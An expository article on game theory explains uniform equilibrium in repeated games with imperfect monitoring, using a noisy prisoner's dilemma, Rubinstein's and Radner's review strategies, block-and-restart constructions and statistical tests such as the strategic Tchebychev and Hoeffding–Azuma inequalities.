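# Uniform equilibrium in repeated games with imperfect monitoring: blocks, restarts and statistical tests

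## What is a uniform equilibrium, and what does imperfect monitoring change?

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same situation again and again, remember what they have learned, and care about what they earn over the whole run. According to the folk theorem, the best-known result in the field, players who see each other's actions perfectly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who departs from it. In many applications, nobody sees that well. In George Stigler's 1964 work on cartels, an early example, a firm cannot observe its rivals' secret discounts and has to guess at them from its own noisy information. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning that players observe signals that depend on the actions played, but not necessarily the actions themselves.

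Theorists have known since about 1980 that players can still cooperate when they monitor each other imperfectly. Roy Radner and Ariel Rubinstein built the first models for problems of moral hazard, in which one party cannot see what the other does. At the end of the 1980s Ehud Lehrer began a more general study of games in which players care about their long-run average payoff. The players divide the game into long blocks, test the signals statistically for cheating, punish for a limited time and then start again. Most of these results use a notion of stability called uniform equilibrium.

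### The stage game and the signals

The stage game is the one-shot game that the players repeat at every stage. It consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each of them, and payoffs that depend on what everyone does. The example throughout is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
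|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns a player one unit more than cooperating, whatever the other does. Yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

After each stage, every player receives a signal. In the general model of Renault and Tomala's *General properties of long-run supergames* (2011), each combination of actions determines a probability distribution over the players' signals. Monitoring is perfect if the signal lists the actions everyone took. A public signal, such as a market price, reaches all players, while a private signal reaches only one. A player with trivial observation receives the same signal whatever happens. Each player earns a payoff at every stage but may not observe it.

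A behaviour strategy tells a player what to do after every possible record of her own past actions and signals, and it may tell her to randomise. If all players follow a strategy profile σ (one strategy for each player), then player i's T-stage average payoff is

$$\gamma_T^i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^i(a_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the combination of actions at stage t and $g^i$ is player i's payoff in the stage game. This average weights all stages equally, unlike a discounted payoff, which gives early stages more weight.

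Two facts about the stage game limit what repetition can achieve. A payoff vector is feasible if it is a weighted average of the entries in the payoff table, since players can reach such averages by varying what they play over time. And no player has to accept less than her minmax level, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she replies as well as possible:

$$v^i=\min_{x^{-i}}\ \max_{x^i}\ g^i(x^i,x^{-i}).$$

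Here $x^i$ is a mixed action of player i, a lottery over her actions, and $x^{-i}$ lists the mixed actions of the others, who randomise independently. (In games with three or more players, the others can sometimes push a player's payoff lower by correlating their lotteries.) In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 2 cooperates with probability q. Player 1's best reply is to defect, which earns her 1 + 3q. This is lowest when q = 0, so her minmax level is 1, and by symmetry so is player 2's. A payoff vector is individually rational if each player gets at least their minmax level. The payoff vectors that are both feasible and individually rational fill the quadrilateral with corners (1, 1), (11/3, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 11/3).

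### An equilibrium for games of unknown length

If the players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma know exactly how many stages there will be, both defect at the last stage, because no later stage remains in which to punish them. Their actions at the second-to-last stage then can't affect what happens at the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier stage. With perfect monitoring, the only equilibrium payoff of the finitely repeated game is (1, 1), however long it lasts. Renault and Tomala show that the same is true under any signalling structure.

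The result depends on two assumptions that look fragile in a long relationship: that everyone knows the last date, and that players will upset the whole arrangement for an arbitrarily small gain. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, observes that the actual length of the game is usually unknown, or at least not common knowledge. Uniform equilibrium drops both assumptions. A strategy profile σ is a uniform equilibrium if its average payoffs $\gamma_T^i(\sigma)$ converge as T grows, and if

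for every ε > 0 there is a T₀ such that, for every T ≥ T₀, every player i and every alternative strategy τ of that player,

$$\gamma_T^i(\tau,\sigma^{-i})\ \le\ \gamma_T^i(\sigma)+\varepsilon.$$

In other words, σ is an ε-Nash equilibrium of every sufficiently long finite game, so no player can gain more than ε in average payoff by deviating alone. The uniform equilibrium payoff is the limit of the average payoffs.

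The order of the quantifiers matters. The players fix σ before knowing ε or T, so the same strategies must work in a game of a thousand stages and in one of a million. T₀ may depend on ε but not on the deviation. Suppose both players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and a player who first sees a defection at stage t waits until stage 2t before punishing it forever. Any one deviation is unprofitable in the long run, because the punishment eventually outweighs the gain. But in a game of 999 stages, a player can start defecting at stage 500 and collect 4 instead of 3 until the end, which raises her average by about a half. In a longer game, she can start later and gain about as much. No T₀ covers all these deviations, so the profile is not a uniform equilibrium.

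Uniform equilibrium is a natural standard for a long game of unknown length. Players who follow one do not have to know or agree on when the game will end, and none of them would gain much from finding out. An exact equilibrium of the T-stage game, by contrast, may depend on the precise value of T.

In a uniform equilibrium, players only approximately optimise. The tolerance applies to the average payoff, so a player who forgoes 0.01 per stage loses 100 units over 10,000 stages. Deb, González Díaz and Renault (2013), in *Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games*, defend the approximation for large communities, where equilibrium behaviour resembles a social norm and people tend to conform unless they would gain noticeably more by breaking it. This defence is less persuasive for a game between two firms that track their profits closely, since they are more likely to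 notice small gains from deviating.

### The folk theorem under perfect monitoring

With perfect monitoring, the uniform equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs. Robert Aumann wrote in 1981 that the profession had known this result for fifteen or twenty years and that "its authorship is obscure".

One half of the proof shows that no equilibrium can give a player who sees the whole history less than her minmax payoff. At every stage, she can work out which mixed actions the others are about to play and choose a best reply. This gives her an expected payoff of at least her minmax level at each stage.

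For the other half, take any feasible and individually rational payoff vector u. The players agree on a main path, a fixed sequence of actions whose average payoffs converge to u. For example, they can reach (3, 3) by cooperating at every stage, and (3.5, 1.5) by alternating between mutual cooperation and a stage in which player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. Each player follows the path as long as the others do. If player j deviates, the others switch permanently, from the next stage on, to the mixed actions that hold j to her minmax level.

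If player 1 deviates from constant cooperation, she gets 4 instead of 3 once, and at most 1 instead of 3 at every later stage. Her total gain is at most 1, so her average gain over T stages is at most 1/T, and any T₀ ≥ 1/ε suffices. On a general main path, the deviator also makes one bounded gain and then gets at most her minmax level, which is no more than her component of u. She can also profit by leaving when the path has so far given her more than its long-run average. Averaged over T stages, that advantage also goes to zero as T grows, no matter when she leaves.

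This construction depends heavily on perfect monitoring. Because the main path is a definite sequence of actions, everyone immediately sees any departure from it and who made it. Sorin points out that a probability distribution over paths would not work. The players never punish by mistake, so the threat of eternal punishment does not lower their payoffs.

Sorin notes one weakness, that carrying out a punishment may hurt the punisher. This is compatible with Nash equilibrium because the players do not actually have to punish. The problem does not arise in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is also the best reply to defection.

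### The running example: a prisoner's dilemma with noisy signals

Now suppose the two players no longer see each other's actions. After each stage, each player privately receives a good or a bad signal about the other. If the other cooperated, the signal is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. If the other defected, these probabilities are reversed. Errors are independent across players and stages. Neither player observes her payoff, because it could reveal the other's action. For example, a player who cooperated and earned 0 would know that the other had defected.

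If the players use the strategies from the proof anyway, each cooperates until her first bad signal and then defects forever. While both cooperate, at least one of them sees a bad signal with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 at each stage. Mutual cooperation therefore lasts a little over five stages on average and survives the first ten with probability about 12%. Once one player defects, the other sees a bad signal with probability 0.9 at each stage and soon defects too, so the long-run payoff is (1, 1).

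These strategies do form a uniform equilibrium. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 gets a bad signal with probability at least 0.1 at each stage, so he cooperates for no more than ten stages on average. Player 1 can earn at most 4 at each of those stages and at most 1 afterwards. Her expected average payoff over T stages therefore exceeds 1 by at most 30/T, which vanishes as T grows. However, the long-run payoff is only (1, 1), which the players could have had by defecting from the start.

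Strategies of this type also fail to sustain cooperation when players discount future payoffs, even if the players are patient. In *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, Compte (2002) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private signals and trigger strategies, under which a player who has begun to defect never cooperates again. He proved that if players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives them payoffs close to the minmax level.

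Ignoring the signals is no better, since each player would then defect and gain one unit per stage. The players need strategies in between, which tolerate an occasional bad signal and let cooperation resume after a punishment. People seem to tolerate occasional bad signals without being taught to. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) had laboratory subjects play a prisoner's dilemma with the same error rate of 0.1, though with different payoffs and a random end. Subjects with private signals cooperated about as often as subjects who saw each other's actions perfectly. The most common cooperative strategies under private monitoring were all lenient, meaning that they let a single bad signal pass, while none of those under perfect monitoring were.

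Private monitoring adds a further difficulty. Suppose player 1 is sure that player 2 cooperated at the first stage, and she gets a bad signal. She concludes that it was an error. Her next move depends on what he saw of her own cooperation, but since the errors are independent, her signal gives her no information about that. She believes with probability 0.9 that he saw a good signal and will go on cooperating, just as she would after a good signal of her own. So she has no reason to punish after one signal and cooperate after the other. Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, show for discounted games that with independent signals the players cannot both start with the trigger strategy for certain. They have to randomise at the beginning, so that a bad signal gives some information about the other's plans. Kandori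 (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the complexity of such games to the players' lack of common information. Uniform equilibrium is less demanding here, because a player may react suboptimally as long as the loss per stage vanishes in the long run.

### Detecting a deviation and identifying the deviator

Renault and Tomala list five obstacles to extending the folk theorem's proof, including deviations that only some players notice and signals that change how hard the others can punish. Much of the difficulty lies in detecting deviations and identifying the deviator, which Deb and colleagues call the two main challenges in deriving folk theorems. Recent work on exact equilibria also centres on these challenges. For example, the folk theorem in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) relies on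 conditions of detectability and identifiability.

If both players in the prisoner's dilemma have trivial observation, neither can detect or respond to what the other does, so (1, 1) is the only uniform equilibrium payoff. In the running example the signals are informative, but a single signal is weak evidence. A player who defects at one stage in twenty gains 0.05 per stage on average and raises the frequency of bad signals about her from 10% to 14%. The other player can detect this difference only over a long record, and even then he will sometimes suspect an honest partner or clear a dishonest one.

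In a two-player game, if player 2 has followed his own strategy and somebody has deviated, it was player 1. With three players, those who did not deviate may not be able to tell who did. Renault and Tomala describe a voting game in which each of three players votes for A or B, and anyone who is alone in her choice wins a euro. After each stage, the players learn only which option had the majority. Suppose players 1 and 2 are supposed to vote A and player 3 is supposed to vote B, but the announced majority is B. Player 3 knows that one of the other two deviated but cannot tell which. Player 2, if she is innocent, knows that it was player 1. That is not enough for players 2 and 3 to punish player 1 jointly because, as Sorin stresses, the deviator's identity has to be common knowledge among the players who did not deviate. Even if player 2 could accuse player 1, player 1 could just as easily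 accuse her.

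## Why is play divided into blocks that restart?

A player who wants to react to cheating, but not to every bad signal, has to collect signals for a while before she judges. For this reason, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2001) define strategies in blocks in *On the MaxMin Value of Stochastic Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. After each block, players discard the record and start afresh because false alarms accumulate over a long game, and because a player who cannot see the other's signals may mistake a punishment for cheating.

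### Why permanent punishment fails

Suppose player 2 tests player 1's record at regular intervals in the noisy prisoner's dilemma, using new signals each time, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. An honest player 1 passes 500 tests in a row with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. On average, her first false alarm comes at the hundredth test. If player 2 then defects forever, cooperation almost surely ends, and the long-run payoff is (1, 1), just as it is when players react to the first bad signal. Lowering the false alarm probability only delays this outcome, as long as the probability stays above some fixed positive number.

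Now let player 2 punish for a limited time. Each review lasts R stages, a failed review leads to M stages of mutual defection, and a new review follows. Assume for the moment that both players know when a punishment is under way. If an honest player fails with probability φ, her long-run average payoff is

$$\frac{3R+\varphi M}{R+\varphi M}.$$

With M = R and φ = 1%, this is about 2.98. The punishment still deters blatant cheating, because a player who defects throughout every review and always fails earns 4 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 2.5.

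The players could instead keep the permanent punishment and make each test more accurate than the last. If the false alarm probabilities of all the tests add up to 1%, two honest players cooperate forever with probability at least 99%. Otherwise, a false alarm makes them defect forever, regardless of later evidence.

### The review strategies of 1979 to 1985

The idea of judging people on a long record comes from work on moral hazard. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses that May Have Been Committed*, has society review the record of an individual who may break a rule by accident, for example by forgetting to declare some income. Society sees every offence, but cannot tell whether it was deliberate. Even an individual who tries to comply offends with probability α in each period. Society punishes an offence in period t + 1 only if the frequency of earlier offences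 exceeds α + α_t, where

$$\alpha_t=\sqrt{\frac{2k\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln\ln t}{t}},\qquad k>1.$$

With α = 0.1 and k close to 1, this margin is about 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 periods and 0.07 after a million.

The margin has to shrink, but slowly. An honest individual almost surely exceeds this margin only finitely often, by the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages of independent draws stray from their mean. Without a margin, society would punish an honest individual infinitely often. Rubinstein points out that if the margin were fixed at ε, the individual could deliberately offend with a frequency of about ε/2 and almost surely be punished only finitely many times.

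Under the shrinking margin, persistent offending does not raise an individual's long-run average payoff. Whenever the offender's average payoff is noticeably above the honest level, his record is over the limit. Society will then punish his next offence, so his average falls by at least α/(t + 1) in the next period. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges, so these small falls add up until his average comes back down. Rubinstein proved that society's lenient policy and the individual's compliance form an equilibrium when both care about long-run averages. He also proved that society could not do better by announcing a different policy.

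In *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981), the reviewer is a principal who pays an agent to act for him. The principal can't see the agent's actions, only their results, which depend partly on luck. Radner considered cooperative arrangements that are Pareto-optimal, meaning neither side can gain without the other losing, and that give both sides more than some equilibrium of the one-period game. He proved that for every ε > 0, every sufficiently long finite game has an ε-equilibrium in which each side gets at least its payoff from the arrangement minus ε.

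Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, studied an insurer who reviews a client's claims. A fully insured client has no reason to spend money on preventing damage, and the insurer cannot see how careful the client is. The insurer therefore charges a penalty premium when the client's average claim exceeds the expected damage under proper care by more than a margin that shrinks over time, and a low premium otherwise. Rubinstein and Yaari proved that the insurer can use such no-claims discounts to enforce any combination of premium and care that both sides prefer to having no contract. The proof assumes that the insurer sticks to his announced policy.

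The penalty ends once the client's record is back within bounds. Rubinstein and Yaari contrast this with Radner's 1981 principal, who keeps punishing until the game ends. They also sketch another policy, suggested by Robert Aumann and Abraham Neyman, in which the insurer judges the client only on his claims since his last punishment. The insurer starts a new punishment when a careful client would be very unlikely to have such a bad record. The threshold for "very unlikely" becomes stricter after each punishment.

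*Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) uses the full cycle of review, limited penalty and fresh start. The principal pays a fixed reward for R periods and then counts the agent's successes. The agent passes if he has at least Râ − B successes, where â is the success probability under efficient effort and B is an allowance for bad luck. A new review begins immediately if he passes, but if he fails, both sides first revert to the one-period equilibrium for M periods. Radner makes M proportional to R and lets B grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R, so in a long review an agent who exerts efficient effort almost always passes, and the allowance is small relative to R.

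Events in one cycle of review and penalty are statistically independent of those in the next, which makes the payoffs easy to calculate. Radner used these strategies mainly for patient players who discount. He notes that without discounting, one can construct equilibria from reviews that become longer and longer. He also points out that his reviews are inefficient, because an agent who has already met his quota, or has fallen too far behind to meet it, has no reason to work until the next review starts.

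### When a punishment looks like cheating

In Radner's model, principal and agent both see the successes, so both know when a review has failed and when the penalty is over. When signals are private, neither player knows whether the other thinks a review has failed or a penalty has ended. Suppose the two players in the running example divide the game into stretches of 1,000 stages and begin by cooperating. After each stretch, each player tests her signals about the other. She cooperates throughout the next stretch if the other passed, and defects throughout if he failed.

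Suppose player 1's test gives a false alarm, so she defects for a whole stretch. Player 2 then gets about 900 bad signals instead of the usual 100. He can't see her signals, so he can't tell whether she is punishing him or cheating him, and he defects in the following stretch. By then player 1 is cooperating again, because player 2 cooperated while she was punishing him. She notices his defections and punishes him. If the tests make no further errors, the players take turns punishing each other forever. Each earns 4 in one stretch and 0 in the next, an average of 2 instead of 3.

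A further error can stop this cycle or turn it into mutual defection. If the tests are as likely to miss a defection as to raise a false alarm, the four combinations of cooperation and defection occur equally often in the long run. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2, however small the error probability is, because more accurate tests make errors rarer but also make the effects of each error last longer.

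The general difficulty, according to Sorin, is that private signals are not common knowledge. After some stages, the players' remaining strategies therefore form a correlated equilibrium of the rest of the game rather than an ordinary one. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on private information that is statistically related to the others' information.

A restart removes this dependence on the past. The players fix the starting dates of the blocks in advance, so they need no signal to coordinate on them. On each of these dates, both go back to cooperating, whatever they have seen. They may punish and counter-punish within a block, but a false alarm can affect at most the rest of that block. Suppose each player's tests raise a false alarm with probability at most 1% over a whole block. Then on average at most 2% of the blocks contain a false alarm. In those blocks a player gets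 at worst 0 instead of 3, so her average loss is at most 0.06 per stage.

### Joining finite equilibria together

If the players forgive everything on a known date, they may seem to invite cheating just before it. How much this matters depends on how much a player can gain within one block. A lemma that Renault and Tomala attribute to Mertens, Sorin and Zamir (1994) makes this precise:

A payoff vector x is a uniform equilibrium payoff if and only if, for every ε > 0, some finite repetition of the stage game has an ε-Nash equilibrium with a payoff within ε of x.

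One direction follows from the definition, because a uniform equilibrium with payoff x is such a profile in every sufficiently long finite game.

For the other direction, choose numbers ε₁, ε₂, … that decrease to zero. For each k, take a length T_k and a profile σ_k that is an ε_k-Nash equilibrium of the T_k-stage game, with a payoff within ε_k of x. The players use σ₁ in l₁ consecutive blocks of T₁ stages, then σ₂ in l₂ blocks of T₂ stages, and so on. They restart at the beginning of every block. The numbers of repetitions satisfy

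$$l_k\,T_k\,\varepsilon_k\ \ge\ T_{k+1}.$$

Call the combined profile σ, and suppose that player i deviates from it. Remembering earlier blocks does not help her, because the others ignore the past and restart their parts of σ_k at the start of each block. She faces the T_k-stage game again, so her expected average payoff over a completed block is at most her payoff from σ_k plus ε_k, which is at most xⁱ + 2ε_k.

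Only the unfinished block at the end of the game remains. Let C be a bound on the size of all stage payoffs. If the game ends after T stages, while the players are using σ_k for some k ≥ 2, the unfinished block has fewer than T_k stages. The players have already completed all the blocks of σ_{k−1}, which took l_{k−1}T_{k−1} stages. By the inequality, the unfinished block makes up at most a fraction ε_{k−1} of the game. In that block the deviator can exceed xⁱ by at most 2C per stage. Altogether,

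$$\gamma_T^i(\tau,\sigma^{-i})\ \le\ x^i+2\bar\varepsilon_T+2C\varepsilon_{k-1},$$

where $\bar\varepsilon_T$ averages, over the first T stages, the value of ε_j that belongs to the profile in use at each stage. In the same way, a player who does not deviate gets at least

$$\gamma_T^i(\sigma)\ \ge\ x^i-\bar\varepsilon_T-2C\varepsilon_{k-1}.$$

As T grows, k grows too, and both error terms go to zero. Neither term depends on the deviation τ. So the average payoffs converge to x, and for every ε the same T₀ works for all deviations, as uniform equilibrium requires.

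The inequality limits how much a deviator can add to her average in an unfinished block after the players move to longer blocks. An ε-Nash equilibrium limits what she can gain over a whole block, but she may have gained much more halfway through, before the others have tested her record or finished punishing her. If the game ends then, she keeps the gain. For example, let T₁ = 1,000, ε₁ = 0.1 and T₂ = 8,000. The condition is l₁ × 1,000 × 0.1 ≥ 8,000, so the players need at least 80 short blocks, or 80,000 stages, before the first long one. Even if a player then gains a full unit at every stage of the first long block, this adds at most 8,000/88,000, or about 0.09, to her average. If the players had moved to the long blocks after a single short one, the same gains could have added 8,000/9,000, or about 0.89.

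Radner's 1981 theorem gives equilibria of finite games, which the lemma can join together. In these equilibria, the principal punishes until the end of the game. When the game becomes one block in a longer sequence, the punishment ends with the block.

### Why the blocks have to grow

If the players repeated the 1,000-stage profile forever, the error would never fall. A player who can gain 0.1 per stage in one block can gain it in every block, because the others discard their evidence after each block. The combined data from many blocks would be enough to expose her.

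In any finite repetition of the prisoner's dilemma, the only exact equilibrium payoff is (1, 1). If a profile for a block of fixed length gives any other payoff, at least one player can therefore gain by deviating, and she can collect the same average gain for as long as the players repeat the block. Part of the problem is that a restart creates a last stage that everyone knows. If each block lasts 1,000 stages, a player who is supposed to cooperate at stage 1,000 can defect and gain one unit, and the others will have forgotten it one stage later. This adds only 0.001 to her average payoff, but she can do it in every block. Longer blocks make this gain smaller and give the players more signals for each test.

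Blocks of fixed length work if the finitely repeated game has an exact equilibrium with the desired payoff, because there is then no approximation error to repeat in each block. This is why, as Renault and Tomala note, every equilibrium payoff of a finitely repeated game is also a uniform equilibrium payoff.

### The set of payoffs is closed and convex

The lemma also implies that the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs is closed, whatever the signals are. Let uniform equilibrium payoffs x₁, x₂, … converge to x. For any ε > 0, some x_n is within ε/2 of x. By the lemma, some finite game has an ε/2-Nash equilibrium with a payoff within ε/2 of x_n, and hence within ε of x. This holds for every ε, so x is a uniform equilibrium payoff too.

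For convexity, take two uniform equilibrium payoffs x and y. For a given ε, let σ be an ε-Nash equilibrium of a T-stage game with a payoff within ε of x, and let σ′ be one of a T′-stage game with a payoff within ε of y. The players use σ in aT′ blocks and then σ′ in bT blocks, restarting each time, where a and b are positive whole numbers. They spend aTT′ stages on the first profile and bTT′ on the second, so their average payoff is within ε of

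$$\frac{a}{a+b}\,x+\frac{b}{a+b}\,y.$$

A deviator gains at most ε per stage in every block, so at most ε per stage overall. By the lemma, this weighted average is a uniform equilibrium payoff. Fractions of the form a/(a + b) come arbitrarily close to every weight between 0 and 1, and the set of uniform equilibrium payoffs is closed, so it contains the whole line segment from x to y.

The players need no public lottery for this, because they can alternate on a fixed schedule. The long horizon matters, however. Sorin observes that even with perfect monitoring, the set of equilibrium payoffs in a game with a fixed number of stages or a fixed discount factor need not be connected, let alone convex. In the uniform case, theorists can construct equilibria for the extreme points of the set they want to sustain and obtain the other payoffs by alternating between them. Lehrer's two-player constructions,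 which also use growing blocks, use this approach.

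## How does a statistical test limit what a deviator can gain?

A restart keeps a false alarm from spoiling the rest of the game, but inside a block the players still have to tell cheating from bad luck, which they do by counting signals. Each block consists of sub-blocks, and each sub-block ends with a test. A player who has followed the plan knows how often each signal should appear if the other player has followed it too. The test indicates a deviation if the observed frequency of any signal differs from its expected frequency by more than a tolerance η.

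In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, player 2 only needs to count bad signals. If player 1 cooperates throughout, about 10% of player 2's signals about her are bad. With η = 0.05, the test reports a deviation when more than 15% are bad.

Sports authorities use a similar method in the Athlete Biological Passport, an example from *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026). They can't see whether an athlete is doping, so they check over time whether her blood and other markers are consistent with natural variation. They impose sanctions once the accumulated evidence makes clean behaviour sufficiently unlikely.

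### False alarms and missed deviations

The test can report a deviation when nobody deviated (a false alarm, or Type I error), or it can pass a player who did deviate (a Type II error).

Suppose a sub-block has n = 1,000 stages. If player 1 cooperates throughout, the frequency of bad signals has mean 0.1 and variance 0.1 × 0.9/1,000 = 0.00009. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance V differs from its mean by η or more with probability at most V/η². With η = 0.05, the false alarm probability is therefore at most 0.00009/0.0025 = 0.036. Hoeffding's inequality, which is usually sharper for averages of many bounded draws, gives exp(−2nη²) = e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. The exact probability is below one in a million, but both bounds extend to players who adapt their behaviour during play, for whom there is no simple exact formula.

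If player 1 defects in a share d of the stages, she gains an average of d per stage and raises the expected frequency of bad signals to 0.1 + 0.8d. With d = 0.125, the expected frequency is 0.2, and she passes the test only if the observed frequency is 0.15 or lower. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most 0.0067. With d = 0.0625, the expected frequency is exactly at the 0.15 limit, so she passes about half the time. With d = 0.01, she almost always passes.

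The test therefore misses small deviations, but these also earn little. Capitaine and colleagues use this fact. They first study a sequential test, which checks the record after every stage, and prove that it catches a player who deviates by always using the same wrong mixed action. They could not cover every pattern of deviation, because no test is reliably powerful against all of them. For a test at the end of each batch of stages, they require only that a player who passes cannot have gained much, and this weaker requirement lets them allow for any deviation.

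Like Rubinstein's margin, the tolerance must shrink slowly as the sub-blocks get longer. A fixed tolerance η would let player 1 gain about η/0.8 per stage forever. The standard deviation of the frequency of bad signals is 0.3/√n. If the tolerance were always two standard deviations, an honest player would fail about 2% of the tests, however long the sub-blocks were. The tolerance must therefore go to zero more slowly than 1/√n, as Radner's allowance for bad luck does.

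A tolerance of n^(−1/3) also works. It equals 0.1 (about 11 standard deviations) after 1,000 stages and 0.01 (about 33 standard deviations) after a million, so false alarms become extremely rare even as the permitted gain shrinks.

### The strategic Tchebychev inequality

A deviator can choose when to defect based on everything she has seen so far. For example, she might guess from the other player's behaviour how her record stands, and defect more when she thinks she has been lucky. An inequality that goes back to Lehrer (1990), in *Nash equilibria of n-player repeated games with semi-standard information*, shows that this helps her little. Deb and colleagues, who adapted it and gave a short proof, call it a strategic Tchebychev inequality.

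Suppose player 2 uses the same mixed action s at every stage and makes a new draw each time, independently of everything that has happened. Let R be an upper bound on the absolute value of player 1's payoff. Then for every strategy of player 1, every length T and every ε > 0,

$$P\left(\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^1(a_t^1,a_t^2)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^1(a_t^1,s)\right|\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2T}.$$

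Here $g^1(a_t^1,a_t^2)$ is the payoff player 1 receives at stage t, and $g^1(a_t^1,s)$ is her expected payoff from that action before player 2's draw. She can use the past to choose her actions, and so her expected payoffs. However she chooses them, there is only a small probability that her actual average payoff differs much from the average of these expected payoffs.

To prove this, let

$$Z_t=g^1(a_t^1,a_t^2)-g^1(a_t^1,s)$$

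be player 1's luck at stage t. When she chooses her action, she knows at most the history $h_t$ of everything that happened before stage t. Player 2's draw is independent of that history and of her choice, so $\mathbb{E}[Z_t\mid h_t]=0$. For any earlier stage r, the history $h_t$ already determines $Z_r$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[Z_rZ_t]=\mathbb{E}\big[Z_r\,\mathbb{E}[Z_t\mid h_t]\big]=0.$$

The increments $Z_1,\dots,Z_T$ are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Given player 1's action, $Z_t$ is her payoff minus its mean, so its variance is at most the mean of the squared payoff, which is at most R². So the sum has mean zero and variance at most TR². By Chebyshev's inequality, its absolute value reaches εT with probability at most TR²/(ε²T²) = R²/(ε²T).

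The increments $Z_t$ are uncorrelated because each has mean zero given the past, whatever player 1 does. They need not be independent. Player 1 can play safe after a win and take risks after a loss, so the spread of $Z_t$ may depend on the past.

Punishments with mixed actions are therefore reliable. Player 1's expected payoff at each stage is at most her best-reply payoff against s, so her actual average exceeds that payoff by ε or more with probability at most R²/(ε²T). For example, suppose player 1 wins 1 if she guesses player 2's coin toss correctly and loses 1 otherwise. Her expected payoff is 0. Over 10,000 tosses, the probability that her average reaches 0.05 is at most 1/(0.0025 × 10,000) = 0.04, even if she sees every earlier toss.

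Deb and colleagues want to rule out a strategy that uses past information to escape punishment most of the time, at the risk of a rare but very harsh punishment. A bound on the player's expected payoff alone would not rule this out. A gambler who doubles her stake after every loss does something similar. She will probably win a little, but she may lose a fortune. In a repeated game, R limits the stakes, so this kind of strategy fails over a long stretch.

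The inequality depends on player 2 making a new draw at every stage. If he tossed the coin once and repeated the result, each stage's outcome would still look fair in advance, but player 1 would win every time after the first. The players must also fix T beforehand, because a player who could choose when to stop would stop while she was ahead. For the same reason, a test that a player can apply at every stage must be constructed differently.

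### From payoffs to signals

The same proof works if a player counts signals instead of adding up payoffs. In the running example, the noise in player 2's signals takes the place of the randomising opponent. Once player 1 has chosen her action, the chance of a bad signal is 0.1 or 0.9, whatever happened earlier, and its variance is 0.09 in both cases. Let d be the share of stages in which she actually defected. The frequency of bad signals is then within ε of 0.1 + 0.8d, except with probability at most 0.09/(ε²T). If she passes a test with tolerance η, then outside this exceptional event

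$$d\le\frac{\eta+\varepsilon}{0.8}.$$

Each defection gains her one unit, so this also bounds her average gain while the other player cooperates. Deb and colleagues write that a deviator in their own model can choose only the empirical frequency of her actions, and only to some extent. The timing of her defections makes no significant difference.

Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance of the increments. A stronger bound, named after Wassily Hoeffding and Kazuoki Azuma, also uses the fact that each increment is bounded. Suppose that, given the history and player 1's action, $Z_t$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c. Then

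$$P\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}Z_t\ge\varepsilon\right)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2T}{c^2}\right).$$

The proof starts from the fact that, for any λ > 0, the expected value of $e^{\lambda Z_t}$ given the history is at most $e^{\lambda^2c^2/8}$. Applying this bound one stage at a time shows that the expected value of $e^{\lambda\sum_t Z_t}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2c^2T/8}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches εT is then at most $e^{\lambda^2c^2T/8-\lambda\varepsilon T}$. This is smallest when λ = 4ε/c², which gives the stated bound.

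When a player counts a signal, c = 1. For payoffs between −R and R, c is at most 2R, so the bound is exp(−ε²T/(2R²)). In the coin-guessing game, this is about 0.000004, compared with 0.04 from Chebyshev's bound. Making the sub-block ten times as long divides Chebyshev's bound by ten and raises the exponential bound to the tenth power. For the test with tolerance 0.05, going from 1,000 to 10,000 stages reduces Chebyshev's bound from 0.036 to 0.0036 and the exponential bound from e⁻⁵ to e⁻⁵⁰.

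### A complete schedule for the prisoner's dilemma

The players can use this test to build a full strategy. Block k consists of k sub-blocks of k³ stages each, so it lasts k⁴ stages. Both players start every block by cooperating, whatever happened in earlier blocks. At the end of each sub-block, each player tests the other with tolerance 1/k. If the test indicates a deviation, the player who ran it defects for the rest of the block. Otherwise, that player continues to cooperate.

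By Hoeffding's inequality, an honest player fails a single test with probability at most exp(−2k³/k²) = e^(−2k). Two honest players go through 2k tests in block k, so the probability of any false alarm in the block is at most 2k·e^(−2k). In block 10, this bound is about 4 in 100 million.

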